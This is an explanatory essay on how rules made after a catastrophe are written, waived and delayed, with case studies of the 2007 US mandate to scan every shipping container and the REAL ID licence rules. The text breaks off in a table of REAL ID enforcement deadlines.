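# How rules written after a catastrophe shape technology policy for decades

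## How a catastrophe becomes a rule, and how rules later change

Governments often respond to a disaster with a mandate, a legal requirement to install a technology, meet a limit or follow a procedure. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) gives examples including the safety equipment lawmakers required of railways after nineteenth-century accidents, the systems for approving new drugs that followed the thalidomide scandal, and the pollution controls that followed London's "killer fogs".

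Three more recent mandates have fared differently. In 2007 the US Congress required every shipping container entering the country by sea to be scanned at a foreign port, but the government has repeatedly postponed the requirement since its 2012 deadline. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima meltdowns, Japan's parliament limited nuclear reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension, and in 2023 it let operators exclude certain years of shutdown from the count. After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The exchanges still use them but have reset the triggers several times. Knowing who wrote each rule, what they knew at the time and who had the power to change it helps explain these different outcomes.

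### From the event to the inspection

An agency rule written after a catastrophe usually follows an investigation, a set of recommendations and a statute, and companies and officials then take time to learn to comply with it. Different people hold power at each stage. Right after the event, the operator of the failed system has most of the evidence. The introduction to *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) lists the investigators who follow: government agencies, legislative committees, think tanks, citizens' groups, scholars and, often, official commissions. They influence which cause gets the most attention and which remedies reach the legislature, but their recommendations are not binding.

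A catastrophe becomes a rule through a statute, which typically creates the duty, sets a deadline and names the agency in charge. Where legislators leave details open, a US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have also required agencies to compare costs and benefits before issuing the most expensive rules. How a rule works in practice then depends largely on the firms that buy and run the equipment, and on the inspectors who decide whether those firms have done enough.

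Real cases skip steps. An agency that already has the legal authority can write a rule without waiting for a new statute, and a stock exchange can change its own trading rules if its regulator approves. Balleisen notes that the process often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and policies are hard to design and carry out. Balleisen's example is the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis.

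### What a commission can and cannot do

A post-disaster commission is a temporary official body that investigates a catastrophe and recommends changes, normally without power to make rules. Permanent US regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission are also called commissions, but they write and enforce rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 temporary commissions that Congress has created since 1989, most of them to study a policy problem or a particular event. Their members may hold hearings, conduct research, analyse data and visit sites. They usually finish with a report to Congress, but they cannot put their own recommendations into effect. Presidents also appoint commissions, which typically report only to the president. Critics say that commissions cost too much, that Congress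 uses them to avoid difficult decisions and that decision-makers mostly ignore the results.

Congressional commissions vary in their access to evidence. Nearly all may hold hearings, but *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) found only 12 since 1989 with the power of subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Legislators may hesitate to grant this power because commissioners, unlike members of Congress, are not elected. Statutes commonly entitle a commission to information from federal agencies but give it no way to enforce a request. If a witness defies a subpoena, the usual remedy is to ask a judge to order compliance.

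Two large inquiries had rather different experiences obtaining evidence. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in 2002 to investigate the attacks of the previous year, reviewed over 2.5 million pages of records and interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries. It issued three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Defense and the City of New York, and settled all three disputes without litigation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created in 2009, needed evidence from private firms, and it reported that the great majority cooperated voluntarily. But Straus and Wolanin also cite a study which found that the commission issued several of its subpoenas only after firms had ignored its requests, and that the firms could then delay until its time ran out. Such delay is possible because the people a temporary body investigates know its deadline.

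After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Congress arranged in advance for a commission to investigate future accidents. A 2005 law requires the president to appoint investigators with subpoena power within seven days of the loss of a crewed US government spacecraft or of anyone aboard. As of 2022, no accident had triggered the law.

In US transport, a permanent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not issue them. A speaker at a US Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-696*) credited its recommendations with prompting requirements for seatbelts and for positive train control, a system that can stop a train automatically. But InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the board's aviation recommendations can wait years for action and that agencies never adopt some critical ones, partly because they have to weigh the expense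 against other priorities. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, compared the board with the more troubled US Chemical Safety Board and concluded that an investigating agency needs independence but also competent leadership and working relationships with the industry and its regulators.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Investigators cannot legislate, so their advice becomes law only when legislators are willing to act. A policy window is a short period when public attention makes a previously impossible law possible. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book is summarised in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, policy ideas developed by specialists inside and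 outside government, and politics, which includes party control and the national mood. While a window is open, people he called policy entrepreneurs can join a problem to a solution when the politics are favourable. They have usually done a lot of work on their preferred solution beforehand.

A disaster can open a policy window. Kingdon called this kind of trigger a focusing event, but he also used the term loosely for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it to something researchers could measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report in *During Disaster* that Birkland defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. DeLeo and colleagues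 think COVID-19 does not meet this definition because the pandemic built up slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it had no definable location.

Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) accepts that the theory works only in hindsight, from effects that researchers have observed. A single disaster often changes nothing. According to DeLeo and colleagues, windows for policy change tend to open when experience of a problem has accumulated over several events, but they also depend on how severe the event was, how people frame it and which institutions already deal with the subject. School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but rarely lead to policy change. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress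 and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

### Why a law can differ from the report, or come before it

A thorough investigation may last longer than the opportunity to legislate. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US legislative response to the financial crisis, in July 2010, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its final report in January 2011. Congress put airport screening under federal control in November 2001, a year before it created the 9/11 Commission. Both laws passed before the commissions had reached any conclusions for legislators to follow.

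In Birkland's account, advocates of change hurry to link an unadopted idea to the problem in the news, while their opponents try to slow the process until people are less alarmed and start discussing costs.

The advocates' ideas are often older than the disaster, which helps to explain why a law can depart from an inquiry's advice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) gives an example from the law professor Roberta Romano. Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, came from existing proposals that their supporters presented as tailor-made for the crisis. Bills also change in the legislature. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history of seven US laws from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, finds no consistent pattern of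 response to crises. It gives more weight to unpredictable events and to entrepreneurs whose proposals changed substantially before becoming law.

A law passed after a disaster is weak evidence about what caused the disaster. Birkland once argued that focusing events lead policymakers to learn about the "real" problem, but he now considers that view incomplete at best. DeLeo and colleagues similarly argue that in many laws that follow an event, legislators simply give existing programmes more money without looking closely at whether those programmes work.

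### What crises change, and when they change nothing

The ten case studies in *Policy Shock* deal with offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) reject the common assumption that crises reliably produce regulation. They suggest that US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps brought no significant regulatory change. Reform can also come without a disaster, as it did when Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. The editors therefore ask how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They mostly chose cases in which some change had followed, which suits that question but means that the book cannot show how often governments leave the rules alone. Any study of mandates that became law has the same limitation.

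The responses they describe range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganised government bodies and tighter standards. Before the book appeared, one of its editors gave a longer list at a conference (Wiener 2014, *Recalibrating Risk*). A government can replace the people in charge, collect and disclose more information, or delegate oversight to private parties such as insurers. It can also raise penalties and legal liability, or pay for research into new technology. Requiring a particular machine or limit is only one option. Tighter standards are an obvious choice when investigators conclude that the old ones were too weak. After Hurricane Katrina, a bipartisan inquiry found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe storms (Bennear 2017, *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of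 policy regret*).

According to Balleisen, whether a crisis leads to significant or cosmetic change depends partly on how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. It also depends on the scale of the harm and on whether there are identifiable villains and victims, a persuasive story about what went wrong, and a run of similar events. People must also feel that it could happen to them, either because the event was near or because they rely on similar technology. Balleisen classified the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as possibly limited or cosmetic.

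The response to a crisis also depends on which institutions already exist. Chatham House, a London policy institute, compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. It concluded that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones. Central banks and finance ministries could act quickly in 2008 because they already had the authority and expertise. The pandemic did far more damage to human life but led to few lasting international institutions or procedures.

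### The form of a rule and the ways it changes

Suppose a town wants to keep small children from drowning in garden pools. It can order every owner to put up a fence four feet high with a self-latching gate. This is a design standard, a rule that specifies the device, method or number to be used. Or the town can order owners to make sure no small child can reach the water alone, and let them choose a fence, a locked cover or a new method. This is a performance standard, which specifies the result and leaves the method open. An inspector can check the fence with a tape measure, whereas checking the result takes judgement or a test. But under the design standard, an owner whose cover works better than a fence must still build the fence.

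A design standard may be little more than a number, such as the maximum age of a reactor or the number of training operations above which a rule applies to an AI model (a compute threshold).

The town can later alter its fence rule in several ways:

- Repeal removes the requirement altogether.
- Recalibration changes the rule's number or trigger while keeping its purpose, for instance by raising the fence from four feet to five.
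- A waiver is a legal power to postpone or lift a requirement without repealing it. The town might give owners two more years because local builders have no fencing left.
- An exemption takes a class of people or things out of the rule, such as hotels that employ lifeguards.
- Expiry ends the rule on a date that its authors fixed in advance. The provision that fixes the date is a sunset clause, and the legislature can renew the rule before then.
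- Drift is a change in what a rule does or is for while its text stays largely the same. If the town's inspectors began to use pool visits mainly to look for illegal building work, the fence rule would have drifted.

A regulator can normally change a number in its own rule by following the required procedure. If the legislature wrote the number into a statute, the regulator can depart from it only as far as the statute allows, and a lasting change requires a new law.

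These distinctions give a common set of questions for comparing seven mandates across security, nuclear safety and finance:

1. What failed in the event itself?
2. What did the mandate require, of whom and by when?
3. What evidence did its authors have, on the day of enactment, that the requirement was feasible and would reduce the danger?
4. What happened afterwards to compliance, and did the rule keep its original purpose?
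5. Who had the legal power to revise it, and did they use that power?

The third question includes a date to make the assessment fair. Legislators may have voted for a technology that looked sound at the time but disappointed everyone ten years later, or they may have only guessed when they chose one that eventually worked.

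## Scanning every shipping container bound for the United States (2007)

The container mandate is unusual because the disaster it addresses has never happened. The attackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners, but the attacks raised the fear, among others, that terrorists would hide a nuclear or radiological weapon in a shipping container. In fiscal year 2008, 611 foreign ports sent 9.8 million containers to the United States, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Exporters, truckers, freight consolidators and terminal staff all handle a container before it sails, and someone could tamper with it at each handover.

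Nobody is known to have shipped such a weapon in a container, though smugglers have used containers to move guns, people and drugs. US officials thought an attack unlikely but potentially devastating. Estimates cited by GAO for the cost of an attack at a US port range from $58 billion to $1 trillion. The lower figure comes from a 2002 simulation sponsored by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, in which weapons smuggled in containers closed every American seaport for 12 days.

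### Two scans, and a system for choosing what to scan

Customs officials use "screening" to mean analysing information about a shipment to judge its risk, and "scanning" to mean passing the container through a machine.

The mandate requires two kinds of scan because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A radiation portal monitor is a gate that detects radiation from the cargo as a truck drives through. It can miss nuclear material inside heavy shielding, and harmless goods such as some ceramic tiles also give off radiation. The second machine makes an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the contents, which an officer can check for dense objects that might be shielding. Together, the scans took three to five minutes per container on average, and five to ten minutes more if officers had to identify a radiation source with a handheld device.

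Before the mandate, US Customs and Border Protection, the Department of Homeland Security agency that handles imports, used these machines on containers it considered risky. Since 2002 it had required shipping lines to send their cargo lists 24 hours before loading. Software called the Automated Targeting System gave each shipment a risk score. At ports in a programme called the Container Security Initiative, American officers asked local customs officials to scan the high-scoring containers and open any that still looked suspicious. If the local officials refused, the Americans could forbid the shipping line to load the container or mark it for inspection on arrival. Companies that proved they had good security received fewer inspections.

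By 2007 this programme covered 58 foreign ports. The agency was also installing radiation monitors at the exits of American ports, and by April 2009 about 98 percent of arriving containers passed through one. The best argument for scanning overseas is that a container reaches these monitors only after it has entered an American harbour, which is too late if it holds a bomb meant for the harbour.

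### What the 9/11 Commission recommended

The 2007 law is called the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, but the commission did not recommend scanning every container. GAO's *Summary of Recommendations* (2004) reproduces the commission's advice on cargo. One part applies only to aircraft and says every passenger plane carrying cargo should have at least one hardened container for suspect items. Only one sentence also covers shipping. It says the Transportation Security Administration should do more to "identify, track, and appropriately screen potentially dangerous cargo" by air and sea, but sets no percentage or deadline and doesn't mention foreign ports. GAO's lawyers added that existing law allowed the agency to do this.

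The commission's broader advice on transport weighs against a universal rule. The commission asked the government to identify which assets needed protection, set priorities by risk and choose the most practical and cost-effective defences. It warned that "perfection is unattainable" and that no single measure is foolproof. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* also treats risk-based priorities as the overarching recommendation for transport. The existing targeting system was much closer to this advice than the mandate was. The commission did ask for specific systems in other parts of its report, on identity documents and border checks.

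### How a test became a deadline

Congress began cautiously with the SAFE Port Act of October 2006, which ordered a pilot at three foreign ports to test whether scanning every US-bound container was feasible. The act also called for full deployment but set no date. That requirement would take effect only after the Secretary of Homeland Security found that the equipment worked. Among other things, the equipment had to produce few enough false alarms, fit with existing systems and not significantly slow trade.

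The 2007 Act, which became law on 3 August, replaced that provision. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* section bars a container loaded at a foreign port from entering the United States unless it was scanned with both kinds of machine before loading. The deadline was 1 July 2012, and the only general exemption is for military cargo. Congress kept most of the 2006 technical tests, but the equipment no longer had to pass them before the scanning requirement could begin. The requirement would instead take effect at the deadline unless the Secretary certified that the equipment had failed.

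Congress made this change two months before the pilot started operating, so legislators had no results from the only feasibility test they had ordered. The department had strongly resisted the bill, according to *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, a 2012 report in the trade publication American Shipper. Customs officials told GAO that the new law turned the pilot from a feasibility test into the first phase of a worldwide programme.

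The rule is an especially strict design standard because it specifies the two machines, where to use them and when. But neither Act specified who should run the scans or pay for them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, assumed that foreign ports would pay to keep trading with the United States. In practice, the US government paid most of the pilot's cost, and officials in Europe, Asia and the Middle East told GAO that they would not pay for a measure that mainly protected Americans.

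### The pilot at seven ports

The pilot, called the Secure Freight Initiative, began in October 2007 at three ports with relatively little US-bound traffic. Customs also arranged with four more ports, most of them larger or more complex, to test the system under harder conditions. GAO compiled the results up to May 2009.

| Port | Radiation scans, average share of US-bound containers | Imaging scans, average share | Share of all containers arriving in the US, 2008 | Scanning by mid-2009 |
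|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 85% | 86% | 0.3% | Continuing |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 76% | 78% | 1.9% | Continuing |
| Southampton, UK | 54% | 56% | 0.2% | Continuing without British customs staff |
| Hong Kong | 3% | 3% | 9.2% | Ended April 2009 |
| Busan, South Korea | 5% | 5% | 7.4% | Began March 2009 |
| Salalah, Oman | – | – | 0.6% | Postponed indefinitely |
| Singapore | – | – | – | Withdrew before starting |

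No port scanned all of its US-bound containers. The three small ports scanned between 54 and 86 percent of theirs, but together they shipped only 2.4 percent of the containers that reached the United States. Hong Kong and Busan shipped 16.6 percent, and neither sustained a scanning rate above 5 percent.

The low figures for Hong Kong and Busan show how little access large ports were willing to give, not how much they could have scanned if they had tried. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight, and both made the imaging scan voluntary because of worries about drivers' exposure to radiation. American officers had already marked most of the scanned containers as high-risk. The Busan average covers only two months. The law gave the United States no power to demand more access, short of turning the ports' containers away.

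Scanning also ran into practical problems. Containers that change ships in port, known as transshipment cargo, never pass through the gate, where a scanner is easy to place, and may be accessible only briefly. Port officials said such cargo made up about half of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah. At Southampton, the terminal operator spent about $60 per container moving rail cargo onto trucks for scanning, and stopped doing so in April 2008. Rain disabled a radiation scanner there and reduced scanning for two weeks, and extreme heat caused problems at Qasim. Some drivers went through the imaging machines too fast for a readable image, and one image was missing a third of the container.

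During the pilot, engineers combined the results of both scans with the targeting data on a single screen, which officers in the United States could read remotely. Honduran customs officials found the images useful for catching drug smugglers. In its June 2008 report to Congress, the customs agency concluded that full scanning was possible on a limited scale, at ports with little traffic, few transshipped containers and a cooperative government, and where the United States paid most of the cost. In *Supply Chain Security*, Caldwell (2012) told a House subcommittee that the agency had cut the programme back to Qasim alone by February 2012.

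### The cost, and the study nobody did

The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy spent about $100 million on the pilot up to June 2009. The customs agency estimated that one scanning lane would cost about $9.7 million and that foreign ports would need roughly 2,100 lanes in all, which comes to about $20 billion. In 2012 Homeland Security estimated the cost of equipment and related technology at $16.8 billion.

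These are rough estimates of the cost of installation. GAO noted that they left out running costs over the life of the programme, delays to trade, changes to ports and higher prices for American consumers. European customs officials thought several large ports would need a fundamental redesign.

In April 2009 the Secretary, Janet Napolitano, considered three options. One was to scan at 70 ports that together shipped over 90 percent of US-bound containers, at a cost the agency roughly estimated at $1.6 billion. Officials admitted that none of their figures followed the department's own guidelines, so the gap between $1.6 billion and $20 billion may be misleading. Still, it suggests that Congress should have asked how much extra security the last few hundred ports would provide. Napolitano rejected the 70-port plan and the option of asking Congress for repeal. She chose to scan at a smaller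 number of ports where the risk seemed greatest.

The SAFE Port Act had required an analysis of whether scanning could expand to other ports, including the cost and the infrastructure it would need. The customs agency said its June 2008 report met this requirement. GAO disagreed, because the report described the difficulties at the pilot ports but did not analyse what other ports would need. The auditors recommended a feasibility study, a full cost estimate and a comparison of scanning's costs and benefits with those of alternatives, and asked the department to give Congress the results. The agency objected to the cost-benefit comparison in particular, arguing that the law did not require one and that the Congressional Budget Office should do it.

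The web page for GAO's *Supply Chain Security* lists all four recommendations as closed and not implemented, because the agency had shrunk the pilot and had no money for the studies. The Congressional Budget Office did publish a report on the costs of overseas scanning and the alternatives in June 2016, nearly nine years after the mandate became law.

### The six grounds for a waiver

The 2007 Act allows the Secretary to postpone the deadline by two years, for one port or many, and to renew the extension for two years at a time. The Secretary must certify to Congress that at least two of six conditions exist:

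1. *Suitable systems are not available to buy and install.* This would have been hard to claim for containers arriving by truck, since the pilot ports had working equipment. It was more plausible for transshipped containers. The acting head of the customs agency testified in 2009 that no proven technology could scan them, although the Department of Energy had mounted radiation detectors on the vehicles that move stacked containers at Freeport in the Bahamas.
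2. *The systems give too many false alarms for use in the supply chain.* The statute sets no maximum rate, so the Secretary has to judge what is too many.
3. *Ports overseas cannot buy, deploy or operate the systems.* This includes ports that do not have the physical space.
4. *The systems cannot work with existing ones where they need to.* The pilot provided evidence against this condition, because combining the scans with the targeting software was its main technical success.
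5. *Using the systems would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo.* The more disruptive the mandate is, the easier this condition is to meet.
6. *The systems do not automatically flag suspicious cargo for trained staff to inspect.* Officers in the pilot still had to examine images themselves.

The Secretary must report to Congress at least 60 days before an extension takes effect. The report must identify the affected traffic, give evidence for the certification and explain what the department is doing to start scanning as early as possible. A year into an extension, the Secretary must tell Congress whether to expect a renewal. Congress does not have to approve extensions or renewals, and the Act does not limit the number of renewals.

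The department first considered granting extensions port by port. Officials thought each site survey would take about two weeks, so a single team would have needed more than 23 years to visit all 611 ports. Separate decisions could also have distorted competition, because a port with an extension would avoid the cost and delay of scanning that a neighbouring port still faced. In September 2009 the department told GAO that it did not need to visit the ports, because some of the conditions for an extension applied everywhere. Under this interpretation, one certification could cover every port worldwide.

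### The extensions

In 2009 the department expected to rely on the fifth and sixth conditions. When Napolitano notified Congress on 2 May 2012, the last day the statute allowed, she cited harm to trade (the fifth condition) and the lack of suitable space at foreign ports (the third). The extension moved the deadline to July 2014.

Her successor, Jeh Johnson, renewed it in 2014 for another two years on similar grounds. SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended* quotes Johnson's letter to the Senate, which described full compliance, even in the long term, as "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of public money. In 2012 the department could still have seemed to need only more time, but by 2014 the Secretary was delaying a rule that he did not expect it ever to carry out.

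Johnson's extension is the latest that can be confirmed. Each extension lasts only two years, so the department would have needed a new one every two years from 2016 through 2026 to keep admitting unscanned containers lawfully, and it is unclear whether it issued them all. The requirement was still in the official text of the statute that the Government Publishing Office certified in June 2025. Overseas ports were still not scanning every US-bound container in September 2022, when GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reported that one port remained in the pilot, which American officers ran remotely. The risk-based programme had meanwhile grown to 61 ports, which handled 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume.

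In October 2018 Congress passed a law that left the 2007 mandate unchanged but told the department to ask for proposals for better scanning technology. The proposals are for ports in the United States, although the mandate applies to ports abroad. The department had to ask for them within a year, and must ask again at least once every five years until it fully implements the container requirements. It must judge proposals by their false alarms, delays and effect on the supply chain, and may test them at up to four ports.

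The 2018 law is also unclear about when these reviews should end. It refers to full implementation of "100 percent scanning of high-risk containers", an older and milder duty in the same section of the code. A customs official had told the Senate in 2014 that the agency already examined every high-risk container before allowing it into the country. Read literally, the law might therefore make the reviews depend on a goal that the agency thought it had already met.

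### Keep the mandate or repeal it?

At the 2014 hearing, Tom Coburn, a Republican senator, accepted that scanning every container might not be viable but argued that the existing rate of two to four percent was too low. He compared the roughly $16 billion cost of equipment with the possible $1 trillion cost of an attack on a major port. On those two numbers alone, the equipment would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of such an attack over its working life by at least 1.6 percentage points. The calculation leaves out running costs and delays, and nobody has a good estimate of how much the scanners would reduce the risk, which officials thought was low to begin with.

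Supporters can also argue that an unmet mandate is useful because it puts pressure on the department, and there is some evidence for this. Johnson told staff to make "a better, good-faith job" of the law's underlying aims by scanning more containers abroad and improving the targeting software. The statute also requires a report to Congress every six months on deployment and costs. Without a mandate, the department could more easily drop the subject.

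The same argument applies to equipment makers and port companies, since a legal requirement for thousands of scanning lanes is likely to create a large market. In January 2009 four of the world's biggest terminal operators formed a group to study the mandate. The group proposed that operators buy and run scanners for containers arriving by truck and recover the cost through fees. The customs agency rejected the plan because it doubted that companies that profit from moving containers quickly would check the results carefully, and because the plan included ports outside the agency's own strategy. European operators did not want to buy machines before the United States had set standards for them, and each extension gave companies another reason to wait.

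Money and demand do not guarantee better machines. Caldwell described two programmes to develop advanced scanners for US ports of entry. The department spent more than $200 million on one before ending it in 2011, and $113 million on another whose machines would not fit in the existing inspection lanes.

Much of the case for repeal came from foreign governments. In May 2008 the European Parliament called on the United States to drop the requirement. A month later the members of the World Customs Organization, which sets international customs standards, unanimously passed a resolution warning of delays and congestion, with the United States abstaining. The organisation thought universal scanning would be "tantamount to abandonment of risk management", an approach that American officials had helped to write into its standards. The European Commission raised the possibility of requiring scans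 of American exports in return, which US customs officials said they would struggle to provide. American diplomats also found it harder to discuss farm exports and chemical rules, because other governments kept bringing up the scanning requirement.

Universal scanning makes officers spend time on images of low-risk cargo that they could spend on suspicious cargo, which may be a better reason for repeal than the price of the machines. British customs assigned 12 officers to the Southampton pilot for six months and then withdrew them, partly because the work kept them from duties such as finding drugs. After that, American officers there found it harder to get containers physically inspected than they had under the older programme. GAO interviewed six companies in the trusted-trader scheme, and three thought universal scanning would weaken the incentive to join because members would lose the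 benefit of fewer inspections.

This evidence makes a strong case against scanning every container as the law requires, but a weaker one against keeping the mandate unenforced, because most of the harms its critics feared would come only from enforcing it.

### Why Congress did not need to repeal it

Without the waiver in the 2007 Act, almost every container arriving by sea would have become illegal to import in July 2012, and Congress would have had to change the law quickly or let trade stop. The waiver allowed the Secretary to prevent this by sending a letter.

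Congress had already acknowledged, in the conference report on the department's 2010 budget, that universal scanning was not feasible for the time being and would cost too much even if it were. Members introduced one bill to delay the deadline by three years and accept either type of scan, and another to drop the mandate if the department certified that its existing programmes were sufficient. Neither changed the statute. Repeal would have required legislators to vote against checking cargo for nuclear weapons, and it would have given importers little that an extension did not already provide. An extension also let supporters of scanning keep their law. In 2014, a group of 70 business organisations wrote to Johnson to praise the extension, though they also said that the requirement was impractical and did not improve security.

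The waiver also made the missing feasibility study less urgent. To certify two conditions, the department had to show only that the mandate would cause problems, not which ports could scan every U.S.-bound container or what would be a workable replacement. Foreign governments and port operators did not know whether the United States would ever enforce the rule. GAO found that even the department had not decided whether its plan for selected ports was a substitute for universal scanning or the first step towards it.

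## Secure identity cards and biometric border checks after 11 September 2001

Universal container scanning has never been put into practice, but two other mandates that followed the 2001 attacks are now partly in force, many years late. One concerns driver's licences, which most Americans use as identity cards. The other requires the government to record the faces or fingerprints of foreign visitors when they arrive and when they leave. Both relate more directly to the attacks than container scanning does, because the hijackers needed visas to enter the country and used American identity cards once there.

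### The hijackers' documents

The 19 hijackers entered the United States a total of 33 times and dealt with consular, immigration and customs officers 68 times. In a report on their travel, 9/11 Commission staff rejected the common belief that these entries were "clean and legal". Three hijackers carried passports with signs of a link to al Qaeda, two carried passports that had been tampered with, two lied on their visa applications, and one stayed longer than permitted.

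The 9/11 Commission thought border officials might have stopped some of the 19 hijackers. *What to Do?*, the main policy chapter of its 2004 report, estimated that better analysis of travel documents and patterns could have caught between 4 and 15 of them, and better use of government databases up to three. Border inspectors did take four hijackers aside for a second inspection, but then admitted them. On the day of the attacks, an airline profiling system flagged more than half of the 19, but the rules required extra checks only on their luggage.

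All but one of the hijackers had obtained an American identity document, and six used state cards to check in for their flights. The 9/11 Commission's appendix records that at least four used false affidavits to get Virginia cards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hijackers Got Illegal State IDs, FBI Says*, men waiting in a car park beside a licensing office in Arlington would swear that a stranger lived in Virginia, usually for $100 or less. Three members of the hijackers' group drove there on 2 August 2001, went with the men to a lawyer's office and came back with the paperwork they needed.

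The exception was Satam al Suqami, the man who had overstayed. Commission staff suggested in their chronology of the plot that he may have avoided applying for a state card because he knew his status had lapsed. He boarded his flight without one, so a card was useful to the plot but not essential.

### What the commission recommended

The commission asked the federal government to set standards for birth certificates and for identity documents such as driver's licences, which states issue. It did not endorse a national identity card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Panel Urges Firmer Security Grip*.

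The 9/11 Commission wanted the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to complete a biometric entry-exit system at the border "as quickly as possible". A biometric is a physical feature that a machine can measure, such as a fingerprint or the proportions of a face. The department had already begun to photograph some arriving visitors and scan their two index fingers, but even after a planned expansion the programme would cover only about 12 percent of noncitizens' border crossings. Records of departures were patchy. The commission doubted that the full system could be ready before 2010, and its executive director, Philip Zelikow, expected the system to cost billions of dollars.

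The system was meant mainly to catch terrorists, but the commission also wanted to connect it to the records of foreigners applying to stay in the country and to include a fast lane for travellers whom officials already knew. In the same chapter, it proposed that the executive should have to show that any security power "actually materially enhances security" and that its use is adequately supervised.

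### A licence law without a hearing

Congress's first response was cautious. A law of December 2004 required the Department of Transportation to negotiate minimum standards for driver's licences with state officials and other interested parties, and to protect applicants' privacy. The negotiators met once before Congress abolished the process five months later and passed the *REAL ID Act of 2005*.

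The House had passed the new law as a separate bill in February 2005 and then added it to an emergency spending bill for the military and tsunami relief. The Senate passed its own version of the spending bill, 99 to 0, without the licence provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers restored them, and senators could then only accept or reject the whole package. *Providing for Additional Security in States' Identification Act of 2009* (2009), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on a bill to replace the law, notes that neither chamber had held a hearing on the law. Legislators had good evidence that licensing offices were easy to cheat but much less on whether states could meet the new requirements, and they had just ended the negotiation most likely to provide it.

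The Act is mostly a design standard, and a detailed one:

- The card must show the holder's full name, date of birth, gender, address, signature and digital photograph. It needs security features against forgery and a machine-readable code, and it can last no more than eight years.
- Before issuing it, the state must check the applicant's identity, date of birth, Social Security number and address, and verify documents with the agency that issued them.
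- Applicants must prove that they are citizens or are in the country lawfully. Someone on a temporary visa gets a temporary card.
- The state must keep copies of the documents for at least seven years on paper or ten as images, and give every other state electronic access to its motor vehicle database.

Congress told federal agencies to refuse a state's cards for any "official purpose" unless the state met the Act's standards, but it did not order states to meet them. The Act lists boarding commercial aircraft, entering federal facilities and entering nuclear power plants as official purposes, and it lets the Secretary of Homeland Security add others. The Secretary can also give a state more time if it has "adequate justification" for missing the deadline.

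### Resistance and delay

In September 2006, organisations representing governors, state legislatures and motor vehicle administrators estimated that the work would cost more than $11 billion over five years. The federal estimate was $14.6 billion over ten years for the draft regulations of March 2007 and $3.9 billion for the final version of January 2008. DHS said that most of the saving came from giving states more flexibility over security and timing. The governors' association disputed the lower figure because it was based on the assumption that only 75 percent of drivers would want the new card. By December 2009 the department had given states about $140 million, less than 4 percent of its own lowest estimate.

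By then, fifteen states had passed laws forbidding their officials to comply with the 2005 Act. The objections included cost and privacy, as the Act had dropped the earlier law's privacy protections. The penalty for defiance was hard to impose because it would fall on passengers. The Senate committee warned that from the end of 2009 millions of people might be unable to board a plane with their licences, and that airport staff might not cope with the extra checks. It recommended a cheaper replacement, which would have set a date for states to start issuing secure cards but no date by which everyone had to have one. Congress never passed it. As with container scanning, a new law was less urgent because the deadline could be postponed.

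| Decision | New date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005, Congress | 11 May 2008 | Original deadline for states |
| January 2008, DHS | December 2009, then May 2011 | Extensions for states that promised or showed progress; the last cardholders had until December 2017 |
| From about 2011, DHS | Varied by state | Case-by-case extensions, then enforcement in phases, with airports last |
| Later DHS rule | 1 October 2020 | Date for cardholders, including air passengers |
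| March 2020, Congress | 30 September 2021 or later | Postponement in the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law |
| 2021, DHS | 3 May 2023 | Further pandemic delay |
| 2022, DHS | 7 May 2025 | Further delay as licensing offices recovered |
| January 2025, DHS | 5 May 2027 | Enforcement still to start in May 2025, but agencies could phase it in |

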